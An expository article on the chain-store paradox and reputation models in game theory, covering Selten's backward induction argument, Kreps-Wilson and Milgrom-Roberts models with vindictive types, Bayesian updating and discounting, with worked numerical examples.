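# Reputations for toughness sustained by a small probability of vindictive types

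## The chain-store game and the threat nobody should believe

In game theory, a player has a reputation for toughness when potential challengers believe it will fight them, even where fighting costs it more than giving way. The reputation can be profitable even when that belief is wrong. A player may fight even though every fight leaves it worse off, because its challengers cannot rule out that it is a rare type that likes fighting. If they stay away for that reason, the player can earn far more from the markets they leave alone than it lost in the early fights.

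Economists developed this idea and its vocabulary by studying firms that want to keep competitors out of their markets. The *incumbent* is a long-lived firm with markets to defend. It faces a series of *entrants*, each of which either enters a market or stays out. The incumbent responds to an entry by *accommodating* it, sharing the market peacefully, or by *fighting* it, for instance with prices so low that both sides suffer. An incumbent's *type* is its payoffs or the rule it follows, which it knows and the entrants do not. A *vindictive type* fights every entry because it prefers to or is bound to. For a *rational type*, each fight taken by itself is a loss.

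Economists long disagreed about whether a rational type would ever fight, mostly in arguments over antitrust law. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, set out the sceptics' case: a price war costs the firm that starts it, a rival who knows the low prices cannot last will wait it out, and new rivals appear once prices go back up. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, open with the contrary view of F. M. Scherer, who thought that a sharp price cut in one market could frighten rivals away from others. On Scherer's view, the firm should weigh the cost of a fight against its effect in all the markets where rivals are watching.

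### Twenty towns

The German economist Reinhard Selten built about the simplest game in which Scherer's reasoning should work, and found that it did not. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974), a working paper that became a journal article in 1978, presents the game as a story about shops. Selten warned that the story only illustrates the game and does not model a real situation, so the argument does not depend on how retail chains behave.

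A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one potential competitor, who decides whether to open a shop or put the money to some other use. The competitors decide in a fixed order, one town at a time, and everyone sees every move. If a competitor stays out, the store gets 5 from that town and the competitor gets 1. If the competitor opens a shop and the store accommodates it, both get 2. If the store fights, both get 0. The store wants the largest total over the 20 towns, while each competitor cares only about its own result. Nobody can make binding agreements.

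Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last move and working towards the first. If competitor 20 opens a shop in town 20, the store gets 2 by accommodating or 0 by fighting, and it has no later competitor to deter, so it accommodates. Competitor 20 can work this out, so it enters, which earns it 2 instead of the 1 it would get by staying out.

Fighting in town 19 would not work as a warning to competitor 20, because competitor 20 will enter whatever happens there and the store will accommodate it. A fight would therefore lower the store's payoff by 2 with no later gain, so the store accommodates, and competitor 19, foreseeing this, enters. With towns 19 and 20 settled, a fight in town 18 would not deter anyone either. The same reasoning applies to town 17, town 16 and so on back to town 1. Every competitor enters, the store accommodates each one, and it ends with 20 ×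 2 = 40.

Most people who hear this feel that the store could do better, and Selten called the alternative the deterrence theory. The store resolves to fight anyone who enters in towns 1 to 17 and to accommodate only in the last three. If the first 17 competitors believe it, they stay out, and the store earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91, more than twice the 40 it gets by the induction argument. The store can do better than 40 even if many competitors don't believe it. If ten of the first 17 enter and the store fights them all, it earns nothing in those ten towns, 35 in the seven where competitors stayed out, and 6 in the last three, for a total of 41.

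The cut-off at town 17 is hard to justify. If everyone knows the store will accommodate in town 18 whatever happens, then a fight in town 17 deters nobody, and the store should give way there too. Moving the cut-off to 16 does not help, since the same objection applies to town 16. The deterrence theory works only if the competitors stop reasoning backward at some town, and the game gives them no reason to stop at any particular one.

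Milgrom and Roberts pointed out an odd consequence of the induction. Even if the store has fought all of the first 19 competitors, which the induction rules out, competitor 20 should still be just as confident of a peaceful reception, because the argument about town 20 does not depend on what happened before. They traced this to its being common knowledge that accommodation is the store's best reply to entry, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) argues more bluntly that the store cannot make any entrant believe it is a predator, since they all know that it is not.

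### Why the threat fails

The store's threat is sound if judged only by the Nash equilibrium, the solution concept game theorists had before Selten. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, explains the concept as self-enforcing advice. Suppose someone recommends a strategy to each player, meaning a complete plan for every situation that could come up. The recommendations form a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from its own plan while the others follow theirs.

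The pair "always fight, never enter" is a Nash equilibrium. A competitor that enters against a store with this plan gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by staying out, so it has no reason to deviate. The store gets 5 in every town, 100 in all, and cannot improve on that. Its plan to fight doesn't lower its payoff, because no one enters.

Once competitor 20 has opened a shop, the store earns 0 by fighting it and 2 by accommodating it, so it has no reason to carry out its threat. According to Econlib, an online economics library, Selten proposed a remedy for equilibria of this kind in 1965, called subgame perfection. A *subgame* is the rest of a game from some point onwards, when everyone knows what has happened up to that point. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that are never reached. "Always fight, never enter"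 fails this test in the subgame that begins when competitor 20 enters. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one given by backward induction, in which competitors enter and the store accommodates them in all 20 towns.

A *threat* is a declared plan to answer another player's move in a way that hurts that player. Game theorists call a threat credible if the player who made it would still want to carry it out when the time came. The store's threat to fight is not credible. The store lacks *commitment*, a binding restriction on its own later choices. If it could publicly sign a contract before town 1 that forced it to fight every entrant, every competitor would stay out and the store would have its 100. Selten's rules don't provide such a contract, so the store is not bound to carry out its threat.

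Trockel tried to rescue the threat by changing the order of moves. He had the store secretly choose its response before the competitor decides whether to enter, arguing that a choice which matters only after entry can just as well be made before it. The competitor must then guess what the store chose. If it guesses "fight", it stays out, and nothing contradicts the guess. In this version deterrence passes a test closely related to Selten's. But the new game leaves out the point at which the competitor has already entered and the store would rather accommodate it, and the whole objection to the threat was about that point. Trockel granted that, with a single town, the new equilibrium is no more plausible than the old one. His case relied on the long series, where a competitor that has watched seven fights in a row has some reason to guess "fight".

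### What Selten concluded

Selten held that the induction is the only correct theory of the game by game theory's own standards, but that he would follow the deterrence theory if he had to play as the store. For him, the paradox is this conflict between a valid argument and sensible behaviour. He thought well-informed players would understand the induction's recommendation to accommodate and still disobey it.

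Selten compared the chain-store game with the repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which two players would both do well by cooperating but each gains by cheating. If the number of rounds is known, the same induction implies that both players cheat from the first round on. Selten thought the prisoners' dilemma could avoid this result because the players may gain extra satisfactions as the game goes on, which would change the payoffs and therefore the answer. He found this solution less satisfactory for the chain-store game.

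His own explanation was a theory that people make decisions on three levels. On the level of *routine*, a person does what worked in similar past situations, and may judge similarity crudely. On the level of *imagination*, the person pictures how things might unfold after each choice, much like a computer simulation. On the level of *reasoning*, the person consciously tries to analyse the situation from explicit assumptions, which come from imagination. A person may reach a decision on one level or on all three, and the decisions can differ. The person then chooses among them by routine, based on which level has worked well before.

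In this scheme, the store's manager concludes by reasoning that the store should accommodate in all 20 towns, but also imagines competitor 6 reading about the fights in towns 1 to 5 and staying out of the market. If experience favours such pictures over long chains of logic, the manager fights, despite having followed the induction and agreed with every step. This is a believable account of people, and it explains how someone can see the rational solution without acting on it. It does not predict when the fighting stops, and it leaves open whether players who reason without limit, and who know this about each other, could ever deter anyone.

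### The same game in simpler units

Kreps and Wilson used different payoff units, which make the later calculations much shorter. The incumbent gets 0 if it accommodates an entrant, −1 if it fights and *a* if its market goes unchallenged. The entrant gets 0 if it stays out, *b* if the incumbent accommodates it and *b* − 1 if the incumbent fights, with *a* greater than 1 and *b* between 0 and 1. *N* is the number of markets. Subtracting 2 from each of the store's payoffs and 1 from each of the competitor's, then halving the results, converts Selten's figures to these units.

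| What happens in one town | Store (Selten) | Store (new units) | Entrant (Selten) | Entrant (new units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 5 | *a* = 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, store accommodates | 2 | 0 | 2 | *b* = 0.5 |
| Entrant enters, store fights | 0 | −1 | 0 | *b* − 1 = −0.5 |

The conversion doesn't change anyone's choices, because shifting and rescaling a player's payoffs preserves the player's ranking of all options, including gambles. With *N* = 20, the store's payoff from universal accommodation goes from 40 to 0, and its payoff from deterrence goes from 91 to 25.5.

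A fight costs the store 1, and each later entrant it deters brings the store 1.5, so in a game without discounting a fight is worthwhile if it deters at least one entrant. Let *q* be the probability that the store will fight. Entering is then worth (1 − *q*)*b* + *q*(*b* − 1) = *b* − *q* to the entrant, who should enter if *q* is below one half and stay out if it is above.

### Why not drop the last town?

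The induction must start from a last town. Firms seldom know of one, and economists often assume that firms plan without a final date, as Rosenthal (1981) noted in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. The paradox might therefore seem to come from an artificial ending and to disappear if the row of towns were endless.

In one sense it does. Milgrom and Roberts worked through the endless version in an appendix. Suppose the store fights every entrant as long as it has never accommodated one, and accommodates forever once it has. Entrants stay out as long as the store has never accommodated, and always enter once it has. If an entrant comes in before the store has ever accommodated, the store gets 0 now and in every later town by accommodating. If it fights, it loses 1 now but keeps 1.5 in every later town.

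The later gains count for less because they arrive later. Write ρ for the discount factor, the weight on a payoff one period later, which lies between 0 and 1. Fighting is then worth

−1 + 1.5(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = −1 + 1.5ρ/(1 − ρ),

and this is positive whenever ρ is greater than 0.4. A store that values next period's money at more than 40 per cent of today's will want to carry out its threat, and the equilibrium is subgame perfect. Nobody needs to doubt anything about the store's payoffs.

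The difficulty is that the game has many other equilibria. One has every entrant coming in and the store always accommodating, which is subgame perfect whether the horizon is finite or infinite. Milgrom and Roberts described a family of equilibria between total deterrence and none. In each, the store accommodates entrants in a fixed list of towns, such as every hundredth town, and fights any entrant elsewhere, so entrants come only into the listed towns. If the store ever accommodates in an unlisted town or fights in a listed one, it accommodates from then on and everyone enters. For a sufficiently patient store, uncountably many such lists give a subgame perfect equilibrium. The theory therefore allows total deterrence, no deterrence and arbitrary mixtures of the two, with no means of choosing among them.

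Their second complaint was that no fight ever takes place in these equilibria so long as the players do not randomise, so the endless game cannot explain the price wars that economists believed they had seen. It is also strange for a theory to rule out fighting over 20 towns, or 20 million, but permit nearly any pattern of it when the number of towns is infinite. Rosenthal, who wanted players to treat one another's moves as uncertain, thought that a firm's early behaviour should hardly differ between a very long horizon and an endless one. That seems right, so the explanation has to work in the finite game.

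### Types and Bayes' rule

In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, dropped the assumption that entrants know for certain what kind of incumbent they face. They showed that a very small doubt is enough to restore deterrence for most of a long series of games. Stating their results requires a way to measure this doubt and a rule for revising it.

The *prior*, δ, is the probability that entrants assign to the incumbent being the vindictive type before play begins. The incumbent's *reputation*, *p*, is the probability they assign to this after what they have seen so far. Milgrom and Roberts defined reputation more generally, as the beliefs that others hold about a player's unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. With only two types, *p* fully describes those beliefs.

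*Bayes' rule* gives the revision. The vindictive type fights every entry. Suppose that the rational type would fight this particular one with probability *f*. After a fight the reputation moves from *p* to

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

which is the share of all the cases that end in a fight in which the incumbent was vindictive.

If the prior is 0.1 and the rational type fights half the time (*f* = 0.5), one fight raises the reputation to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18. A second fight with the same *f* raises it to about 0.31. One accommodation at any stage lowers it to 0, since the vindictive type never accommodates. Entrants learn more from a fight when *f* is lower. If the rational type was certain to fight, the reputation stays at 0.1, because both types would have fought. If the rational type would never have fought, a single fight raises the reputation to 1, because only a vindictive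 incumbent would have fought.

Kreps and Wilson built this rule into their solution concept, *sequential equilibrium*. It requires every move to be optimal given the mover's beliefs, even at points that play never reaches, and beliefs to follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. In Selten's game, Bayes' rule does not apply after a fight, because the entrants' prior is 0 and the rational store never fights, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0. If the prior is above 0, however small, the rule gives an answer after a fight, provided the store has never accommodated an entrant. Once the store has accommodated one, its reputation is 0 and the entrants do not expect a rational store to fight again, so a later fight leads back to 0 divided by 0. Kreps and Wilson simply assume that the entrants then remain convinced that the store is rational.

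## How a small chance of a vindictive incumbent deters entry

Kreps and Wilson made one change to Selten's game. Before the first market, the incumbent is randomly assigned to be rational or vindictive, and only the incumbent learns which. A rational incumbent gets 0 for accommodating and −1 for fighting, as before, while a vindictive one gets 0 for fighting and −1 for accommodating. Both types get *a* from a market that nobody enters, so even the vindictive type would rather have no challengers. Entrants could be unsure of the incumbent's type for ordinary reasons, such as not knowing its costs or suspecting that its owner enjoys being tough.

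The markets are now numbered in reverse order. Entrant 20 moves first and entrant 1 moves last, so *n* is the number of markets that remain when entrant *n* chooses.

Subgame perfection helps little in this game, because it tests plans only at points where everyone knows what has happened so far, and the entrants never know which type chance picked. The solution is therefore a sequential equilibrium, a concept Kreps and Wilson (1982) proposed in *Sequential Equilibria*.

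The rational incumbent has to change its behaviour somewhere along the row of markets. It can't accommodate every entrant. If entrants expected it to, a fight in the first market would convince all later ones that they faced the vindictive type, as Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 9* of an MIT course. In the running example, with *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0.5 and *N* = 20, that fight would lower the incumbent's payoff by 1 in the first market and raise it by 19 × 1.5 = 28.5 over the later ones. The incumbent can't fight every entrant either, because in the last market there is nobody left to deter.

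### Working back from the last market

In market 1 a rational incumbent accommodates and a vindictive one fights, so the probability of a fight equals the reputation *p*. Entry is therefore worth *b* − *p* to entrant 1, which enters if the reputation is below 0.5 and stays out if it is above.

Suppose that entrant 2 has entered. A rational incumbent that accommodates reveals that it is rational and earns 0 from both markets. If it fights, it loses 1, so fighting is worthwhile only if entrant 1 then stays out often enough to make up the loss.

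If the incumbent's reputation is already above 0.5, both types fight. Entrant 1 therefore learns nothing from the fight, still puts the chance of a vindictive incumbent above one half, and stays out. Fighting earns the rational incumbent −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so it fights for certain.

When the reputation is below 0.5, the rational type must fight with some probability *f* between 0 and 1. If it always fought, a fight would leave the reputation unchanged, so entrant 1 would enter and the incumbent would have lost 1 with no gain. If it never fought, a single fight would raise the reputation to 1 and keep entrant 1 out, so the rational type would want to fight.

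A player randomises only when it is indifferent. For the incumbent, this means that a fight must be worth exactly 0, so entrant 1 must respond to a fight by staying out with probability 1/*a* = 2/3, because −1 + (2/3) × 1.5 = 0. But entrant 1 will randomise only if it is indifferent too, and that happens only at a reputation of exactly *b*. So the fight has to lift the reputation to *b*, no more and no less. Putting this into Bayes' rule,

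*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = *b*, which gives *f* = *p*(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *p*)*b*).

If entrant 2 enters, the total chance of a fight from either type of incumbent is *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *p*/*b*. Entrant 2 stays out if this chance is above *b*, that is, if *p* is above *b*² = 0.25.

Entrant 2 is easier to deter than entrant 1. A reputation of 0.3 deters entrant 2 but not entrant 1, because a rational incumbent would fight entrant 2 with probability 3/7 to discourage entry in the last market. Since a vindictive incumbent would also fight, entrant 2 faces a 60 per cent chance of a fight overall.

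The same steps carry over to market 3, with *b*² in place of *b* as the reputation that a fight must produce, then to market 4 with *b*³, and so on up the row. In market *n*:

- A rational incumbent fights for certain if its reputation is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹.
- Below that level it fights with probability *p*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) / ((1 − *p*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹), and a fight lifts its reputation to exactly *b*ⁿ⁻¹.
- The overall chance of a fight is then *p*/*b*ⁿ⁻¹. So entrant *n* enters if *p* is below *b*ⁿ and stays out if *p* is above it. If *p* equals *b*ⁿ, the entrant is indifferent and stays out with probability 1/*a*.

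A rational incumbent with a reputation of exactly *b*ⁿ in market *n* has a 2/3 chance of earning 1.5 from entrant *n* and expects nothing after that. The reputation is therefore worth 1, the same amount the incumbent lost in the fight that produced it. This makes the incumbent indifferent about whether to fight, so it has no incentive to fight with exactly the required probability. That probability is the only one at which all the players' calculations are consistent.

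With *b* = 0.5 the thresholds double from one market to the next:

| Market | Entrant stays out if reputation is above | Rational incumbent surely fights if reputation is at least | Chance of a fight at reputation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |

### Twenty markets with a prior of 0.1

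Kreps and Wilson trace the play when the prior probability of a vindictive incumbent is 0.1, and the same prior can be used for Selten's 20 towns. Entrant 20 believes that the incumbent is rational with probability 0.9, but also that a rational incumbent would certainly fight, since accommodating would lose it the income from most of the later markets. Entrant 20 therefore stays out. This reveals nothing about the incumbent, so its reputation for being vindictive remains at 0.1 and entrant 19 reasons the same way, as does each later entrant down to entrant 5.

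In market 4 the rational incumbent would no longer always fight. If it did, a fight would leave its reputation at 0.1, which is too low to keep entrant 3 out. It would instead fight with probability 7/9. Including the vindictive type, the overall probability of a fight is still 80 per cent, so entrant 4 stays out as well.

Entrant 3 enters. A rational incumbent fights it with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, and entry is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

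If the incumbent accommodates entrant 3, it reveals that it is rational, and entrants 2 and 1 both enter and are accommodated. If it fights, its reputation rises from 0.1 to 0.25, the level at which entrant 2 is indifferent between entering and staying out. Entrant 2 stays out with probability 2/3. If it does, the incumbent's reputation remains at 0.25, which is too low to deter entrant 1. If entrant 2 enters instead, a rational incumbent again fights with probability 1/3, and a second fight raises its reputation to 0.5. Entrant 1 is then indifferent and stays out with probability 2/3.

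For a rational incumbent, the last three markets can go in five ways:

| Course of markets 3, 2 and 1 | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodates all three entrants | 66.7% | 0 |
| Fights entrant 3; entrant 2 stays out; accommodates entrant 1 | 22.2% | 0.5 |
| Fights entrant 3; accommodates entrants 2 and 1 | 7.4% | −1 |
| Fights entrants 3 and 2; entrant 1 stays out | 2.5% | −0.5 |
| Fights entrants 3 and 2; accommodates entrant 1 | 1.2% | −2 |

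A rational incumbent's expected payoff from the last three markets is 0, the same as if everyone knew its type. Its whole gain comes from the first 17 markets, where it expects to earn 17 × 1.5 = 25.5, compared with the 30 it would earn across all 20 if nobody ever entered. If the entrants' prior probability that the incumbent is vindictive were 0, it would earn nothing.

Selten's deterrence theory also predicted 25.5 for the store, but without a reason for its cut-off at town 17. In this model, the prior and *b* determine the cut-off. Any prior between 1/16 and 1/8 gives 17 quiet markets, and a prior of 0.05 gives 16.

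### Why entrants give way to a probable bluff

Entrant 20 thinks there is a 90% chance that the incumbent is rational and would much rather not fight. It stays out anyway because a rational incumbent would mimic a vindictive one to keep later entrants in doubt about its type. The small chance that the incumbent is vindictive matters mainly because it makes this mimicry possible.

In this equilibrium, watching the incumbent fight does not make entrants more convinced that it is vindictive until the last few markets, contrary to most people's intuition about the chain-store game. If entrants 20 to 5 all entered by mistake and the incumbent fought all 16 of them, its reputation would still be 0.1, because both types would have fought every time. The threat of a fight still deters entry in those markets.

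Fights are also rare. A rational incumbent has a two-in-three chance of getting through all 20 markets without a fight, and the average number of fights is about 0.37. A vindictive incumbent looks the same for the first 17 markets, since nobody challenges it either. An outside observer who saw a long peaceful record could not tell whether the incumbent was vindictive, was rational and feared, or had never faced anyone who wanted to enter. Long and costly fights require doubt about the entrants' payoffs as well.

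In the original game, the incumbent can deter entry without fighting because the entrant moves first and the incumbent has to respond only if someone enters. Kreps and Wilson also consider a version in which the incumbent and entrant choose at the same time. In the early markets of that version, the rational incumbent always takes the tough action, even though it does worse in that market by doing so, whatever the entrant does. The entrants back down, as they do in the original game, but the incumbent has to keep acting tough rather than just be ready to.

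Before 1982, economists studying deterrence had mostly asked how a firm could make fighting entrants worthwhile. Kreps and Wilson cite work by Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit in which an incumbent builds extra capacity or a sales network in advance so that a price war becomes its best reply to entry. In a repeated game, the firm needs only to be able to fight, and perhaps to do something that makes entrants think fighting is more likely to be in its interest, while whether it actually is matters much less.

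Their other example of mimicry involves a monopolist that sells a durable product and can't rent it out. It may do better with a small factory than a large one, because the small factory stops it from overproducing later. If buyers can't observe the factory's size, a producer with a large one can restrain its output and pass for a producer with a small one.

### What one accommodation costs

Deterrence depends on how much the incumbent would lose by accommodating a single entrant. If entrant 20 entered, a rational incumbent that fought would lose 1 but keep 16 later markets free of entry, worth 24 in total. If it accommodated, it would get 0 in that market and in every later one. Kreps and Wilson concede that reputation is easy to lose in their model and that this helps their result, because an incumbent works harder to keep a reputation that it can lose more easily.

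In the last few markets, a rational incumbent sometimes accommodates, so Bayes' rule implies that an incumbent who accommodates loses its reputation for toughness. In the early markets, both types fight any entry in equilibrium. An accommodation in market 20 therefore has probability zero, Bayes' rule does not apply, and the theorist has to specify what entrants would believe. Kreps and Wilson assume that the reputation falls to 0.

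A smaller fall in reputation would be enough, but in the example an accommodation in market 20 must bring the reputation below 1/16. If it stayed between 1/16 and 0.1, entrants 19 to 4 would stay out just as they would after a fight, so the rational incumbent would accommodate and avoid the cost of fighting. Early deterrence therefore depends on entrants who would treat a single accommodation as strong evidence of weakness.

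The damage also lasts, because the entrants ignore any later fight. Nöldeke and van Damme, in *Switching Away From Probability One Beliefs*, studied models that restrict players in this way, so that a player who becomes certain of something can never doubt it again. They found the restriction dubious in principle and showed that in repeated signalling games it generally leads to too much *pooling*, where different types behave alike.

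Their doubt does little to weaken the chain-store result. Kreps and Wilson point out that a fight after an earlier accommodation could restore the reputation to *b*ⁿ⁻¹, the level at which the next entrant is indifferent. A rational incumbent would then expect to gain back exactly what it lost by fighting, so it would have no reason to start rebuilding its reputation. The equilibrium and the zero payoff after an accommodation would still hold. If a fight restored the reputation any further, the rational incumbent would want to fight and the equilibrium would break down.

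In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2026) proved a stronger result for a related game in which the vindictive type must fight and outside news about the incumbent's type arrives each period. In every equilibrium, once an incumbent has no reputation left, all the remaining entrants enter, it accommodates each of them, and it earns nothing more. Dilmé and Kolb also value a reputation as the income the incumbent collects before the first entry, since it expects to earn nothing from then on. A higher reputation is worth more because it delays that entry.

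### How small the chance can be

Suppose that the prior is one in a thousand instead of one in ten. The threshold for entrant 10 is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, which is just below the prior, so entrant 10 still stays out. Entrant 9 enters. Dividing the prior by 100 has therefore raised the number of markets open to entry only from three to nine, and over 20 markets a rational incumbent now expects a total payoff of 11 × 1.5 = 16.5. In a row of 1,000 markets, the first 991 entrants would stay out.

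The number of exposed markets grows with the logarithm of the prior because reputation grows by multiplication. Someone who enters must think that a fight has a probability of at most *b*. So if a fight follows, Bayes' rule divides the reputation by *b* or by something smaller, and with *b* = 0.5 the reputation at least doubles. A reputation that starts at 0.1 can double only three times before it passes 0.5, and above 0.5 nobody enters. A reputation that starts at 0.001 can double nine times. In general the exposed stretch is about

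log δ / log *b*

markets long, and the length of the row does not come into it. Wolitzky states the theorem in this form: for any prior above 0, the entrants stay out until a final stretch whose length is the same however many markets there are.

Deterrence depends on how many occasions the incumbent has left to show that it is tough, not on how much is at stake in each. Kreps and Wilson imagine splitting the same contest into smaller, more frequent rounds. If every market in the example became ten rounds, each for a tenth of the money, there would be 200 rounds, and the exposed stretch would still be three rounds long. The rational incumbent would then expect 197 × 0.15 = 29.55 out of a possible 30. The result is the same whether the challengers are 20 separate firms or one firm that tries 20 times, as long as everyone knows the challenger's payoffs.

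The number of markets exposed to entry depends strongly on *b*, which measures how attractive entry is relative to the damage a fight does to the entrant. At *b* = 0.2, an entrant gains 0.2 if the incumbent accommodates and loses 0.8 if it fights, and a prior of 0.1 leaves only the last market exposed. At *b* = 0.9, an entrant gains 0.9 or loses 0.1. The same prior would then leave 21 markets exposed, and since there are only 20, the first entrant comes in. The incumbent's own gain *a* affects how much the markets where entry is deterred are worth to it but, as long as *a* is above 1, does not affect their number.

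For the same reason, deterring entry in a short row of markets requires a large prior. With two markets and *b* = 0.5, the prior has to be above one half to keep out both entrants. *Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, works through a two-entrant game with different payoffs and a "hotheaded" incumbent who values a fight as much as a gain of $2 million. In that game, both entrants stay out in equilibrium if the prior is at least one third.

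### The jump at zero

Kreps and Wilson point out that as the row of markets gets longer, the rational incumbent's average payoff per market approaches *a* for any prior above 0, however small, but is 0 at every length if the prior is exactly 0.

With 20 markets, the incumbent's expected payoff falls by 1.5 each time the prior probability that it is vindictive halves, and reaches 0 once the prior drops below 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Adding markets lowers this threshold, so smaller priors can still benefit the incumbent. The payoff jumps at a prior of zero only in the limit, as the number of markets goes to infinity.

 

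Selten's conclusion holds for a prior of exactly 0, and no real entrant could be that sure of a stranger's motives.

Even an entrant who is sure that the incumbent is rational may have reason to stay out. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that similar equilibria exist when every entrant knows the incumbent is rational but is unsure whether the other entrants know it. Each entrant then fears that the incumbent will fight to protect its reputation with the others. The incumbent may fight even if it knows that all the entrants know it is rational, because fighting helps persuade later entrants that it is unaware of their knowledge. Selten's induction requires the incumbent's payoffs to be common knowledge, which is a strong assumption for real markets.

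### How patient the incumbent must be

So far a payoff in the last market has counted as much as one in the first. Now suppose the incumbent discounts later payoffs by a factor ρ per period. Kreps and Wilson found three cases, separated by ρ = 1/*a* and ρ = 1/(*a* + 1), which are about 0.67 and 0.4 in the example.

If ρ is above 0.67, the incumbent gains more from deterring the next entrant than it loses from a fight. The equilibrium keeps its form, with the same thresholds and the same 17 markets without entry. The only change is that indifferent entrants have to stay out more often, with probability 1/(ρ*a*), to make up for the delay. At ρ = 0.9 that probability is 0.74 instead of 0.67. A rational incumbent then expects about 12.5 out of a possible 13.2, a larger share than before, because the markets where entry may occur come last and are discounted most.

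If ρ is between 0.4 and 0.67, the incumbent must deter more than one entrant to make up for the loss from a fight. At ρ = 0.5, deterring entry in the next market is worth 0.75 and in the one after it 0.375, so the incumbent needs to deter both entrants. Entrants far from the end still stay out, because the incumbent would fight them. Play in the last few markets becomes complicated, much as it does without discounting when *a* is below 1. In that case, an entrant's choice depends on the moves in the most recent markets as well as on the incumbent's reputation.

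Below 0.4, the effect disappears because the incumbent is too impatient. As in the endless game, even keeping out every later entrant forever would not make up for the cost of one fight. A rational incumbent therefore accommodates the first entrant instead of imitating a vindictive one, and entrants stay out only if they think the incumbent is more likely vindictive than not.

### Could the players settle on something else?

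The infinitely repeated game had so many equilibria that it predicted almost nothing, so Kreps and Wilson needed to know whether their own game had equilibria other than the one they found. It does have some. For example, "always fight, never enter" is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is not a sequential equilibrium because a rational incumbent would not fight in market 1.

Another, more troublesome equilibrium is sequential. With two markets, *b* = 0.5 and a prior probability of 2/3 that the incumbent is vindictive, entrant 2 enters and both types of incumbent accommodate it. Entrant 1 then stays out if it has seen accommodation and enters if it has seen a fight.

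Every move here is optimal given entrant 1's beliefs. Both types accommodate entrant 2, so accommodation leaves the reputation at 2/3, and entrant 1 does best to stay out. Neither type is supposed to fight, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what entrant 1 believes after a fight. Kreps and Wilson suppose that a fight would lower the reputation to 1/4, at which entrant 1 does best to enter. With *a* = 1.5, a vindictive incumbent gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 by accommodating entrant 2 and 0 by fighting both entrants. It therefore accommodates entrant 2 to preserve its reputation for toughness, even though it would enjoy fighting.

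Kreps and Wilson reject this equilibrium as not very sensible, because entrant 1 should think a vindictive incumbent at least as likely as a rational one to fight unexpectedly. If a fight did keep entrant 1 out, a vindictive incumbent would raise its payoff from 0.5 to 1.5 by fighting, while a rational one would get only 0.5, compared with 1.5 from accommodating. Only the vindictive type could gain by fighting, so entrant 1 has no good reason to take a fight as a sign of weakness.

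Beliefs are called *plausible* if fighting never lowers the incumbent's reputation. More exactly, if two histories differ only in that the incumbent fought in some markets of the first where it accommodated in the second, its reputation must be at least as high after the first. Under this condition, equilibrium play is unique unless the prior equals one of the thresholds *b*ⁿ, in which case one entrant is indifferent and may either enter or stay out. Beliefs after moves that should never happen can still vary, but this doesn't affect what the players do.

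The condition on plausible beliefs is needed only because a vindictive incumbent who prefers to fight could still choose not to. If a rule binds the vindictive incumbent to fight every entrant, the two-market equilibrium above can't arise, because the incumbent would have to break that rule. Wolitzky states the theorem for an incumbent bound in this way, and it covers every sequential equilibrium without the condition. Dilmé and Kolb likewise get a single outcome for almost every prior in their game with outside news.

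## What the vindictive type can be, and how much depends on the choice

Entrants may fear different kinds of vindictive incumbent. Kreps and Wilson gave their vindictive incumbent payoffs that make it prefer fighting to sharing in every market. Economists call this a *payoff type*, meaning a rational player that differs from the ordinary incumbent only in its preferences.

Milgrom and Roberts assumed instead that every profit-seeking incumbent loses from each fight considered on its own. The entrants in their model are not certain that the incumbent is choosing its responses. It might be following a fixed rule such as "fight every entrant", or it might have bound itself to that plan before the game began. Economists call such a player a *commitment type*.

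Milgrom and Roberts thought a sensible entrant could have this doubt for several reasons. The markets may be part of a larger contest in which the firm's best plan is to fight here. The firm may have committed itself to fighting in a way the entrants did not see. A group of managers with different aims may make its decisions, and such a group need not maximise anything. The firm may also be mistaken about how its rivals think. If it believes that entrants simply expect the past to repeat itself, it will fight because it expects each fight to deter later entry.

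As Milgrom observed, entrants can also have doubts about one another, even when they all know that the incumbent is rational.

### Incumbents with different fighting costs

In the model of Milgrom and Roberts, every rational incumbent loses by fighting, but the size of the loss varies and only the incumbent knows its own. The incumbent gets 1 from a market that nobody enters and 0 from one that it shares. An entrant gets 1 if the incumbent accommodates it, 0 if the incumbent fights, and β if it stays out and uses its money elsewhere, where β is below 1 and differs between entrants.

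The entrants give weight 1 to the rational incumbents taken together, a small weight ε to an incumbent that fights automatically, and another small weight to one that accommodates automatically. The prior probability of a vindictive type is therefore very close to ε.

Milgrom and Roberts rank the rational incumbents from 0 to 1, with 1 having the lowest cost of fighting. In equilibrium each market *n* has a cut-off, *x*ₙ. If a rational incumbent has never accommodated entry, it fights in market *n* when its rank is above *x*ₙ and accommodates otherwise. In the last market the cut-off is 1, so no rational incumbent fights there. The cut-off falls as the number of remaining markets rises, until it reaches its minimum.

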